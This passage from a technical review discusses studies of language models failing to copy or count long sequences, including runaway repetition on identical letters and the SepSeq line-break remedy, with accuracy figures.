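Guo and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. These models copied random strings almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on strings with long runs of the same letter. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters. At four letters per token, that is almost exactly the researchers' 20,000-token limit, so the model probably stopped only because it reached the limit.

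This looks like the endless repetition in the proof, but the run was probably too short for the proof to explain it. In one of OpenAI's tokenizers, for example, 300 b's become 75 tokens. That is far below any threshold the proof gives for 16-bit numbers, and below the 256 additions after which a running total of ones stops increasing in bf16. Context matching can explain why a model doesn't stop even after such a short run.

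Qwen3.5 also made errors that neither explanation predicts. It stopped too early on another string of 300 identical letters, and it returned nothing in 112 cases, all on strings with long runs. The model could stop too early or too late if it estimated its position only roughly, as in the mixture of position and context that Wen and colleagues propose.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* tested copying in two models, the newest in these studies. The models had to pass rows of identical items, the same rows used in the counting test, unchanged to a software tool. One could copy up to 420 items and count up to 352, while the other could copy up to 448 but count only up to 89. The counting capacities match those of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

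To copy 448 items exactly, a model has to distinguish the state after 447 copied items from the state after 448. The model with a counting capacity of 89 could do this, so its counting errors just above 89 don't show that it could no longer distinguish neighbouring lengths. Copying may be easier because the model can compare its progress with the source at each step, whereas counting requires it to turn the length into a number.

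Beyond their limits, the two models made opposite errors. The one with the higher counting capacity left out whole blocks, making its rows 50 to 200 items too short. The other duplicated items and wrote up to 475 too many. The test doesn't show whether the models failed at reading the row, tracking their position or deciding when to stop. Software can avoid these errors by giving the tool a reference to the stored data, so the model doesn't have to copy it.

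### Long lists without repetition

Some copying failures don't involve repeated text. *SepSeq* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Qwen3-30B on copying lists of random numbers between −10 and 10 with three decimal places.

| Numbers in the list | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 32 | 100% | 100% |
| 33 to 128 | 100% | 72% |
| 129 to 256 | 100% | 32% |
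| 257 to 512 | 14% | 0% |
| 513 to 1,024 | 0% | 0% |

There are about 20,000 such numbers, so even in a list of 500, a pair of neighbouring numbers hardly ever repeats. Matching the last two numbers would almost always identify the right place, so ambiguous context can't explain the drop. A run of identical tokens can't explain it either.

Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to softmax attention dispersing over long inputs, but they didn't measure attention in this copying test. A limit on output length could also cause a sudden drop. Decimals took about seven tokens each in their other tests, so a list of 300 of them would take roughly 2,000 tokens.

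The proposed remedy, also called SepSeq, replaces the usual space or comma after every sixteenth number with a line break. This needs no training and doesn't lengthen the input. Across nine models and ten tasks, it raised average accuracy from 51.6 to 69.9 per cent. Accuracy rose from 42.7 to 76.7 per cent at counting the 1s in a binary list, and from 38.8 to 86.6 per cent at finding the position of the last 1. But the line breaks lowered accuracy in the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

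The researchers did not repeat the copying test with line breaks. The closest evidence comes from tasks where the model wrote a program to find the answer, which can require copying the numbers into the code. Line breaks raised accuracy on those tasks from 78.9 to 84.5 per cent.

Sun and colleagues found that line breaks attract more attention than spaces and reduce attention to earlier lines. They argue that this limits dispersion by keeping attention on a short stretch of numbers. But line breaks also make counting easier. To find the position of the last 1, the model can count complete lines of 16 and then the numbers in the last line, instead of counting several hundred separate items. The gains in accuracy are consistent with both explanations.
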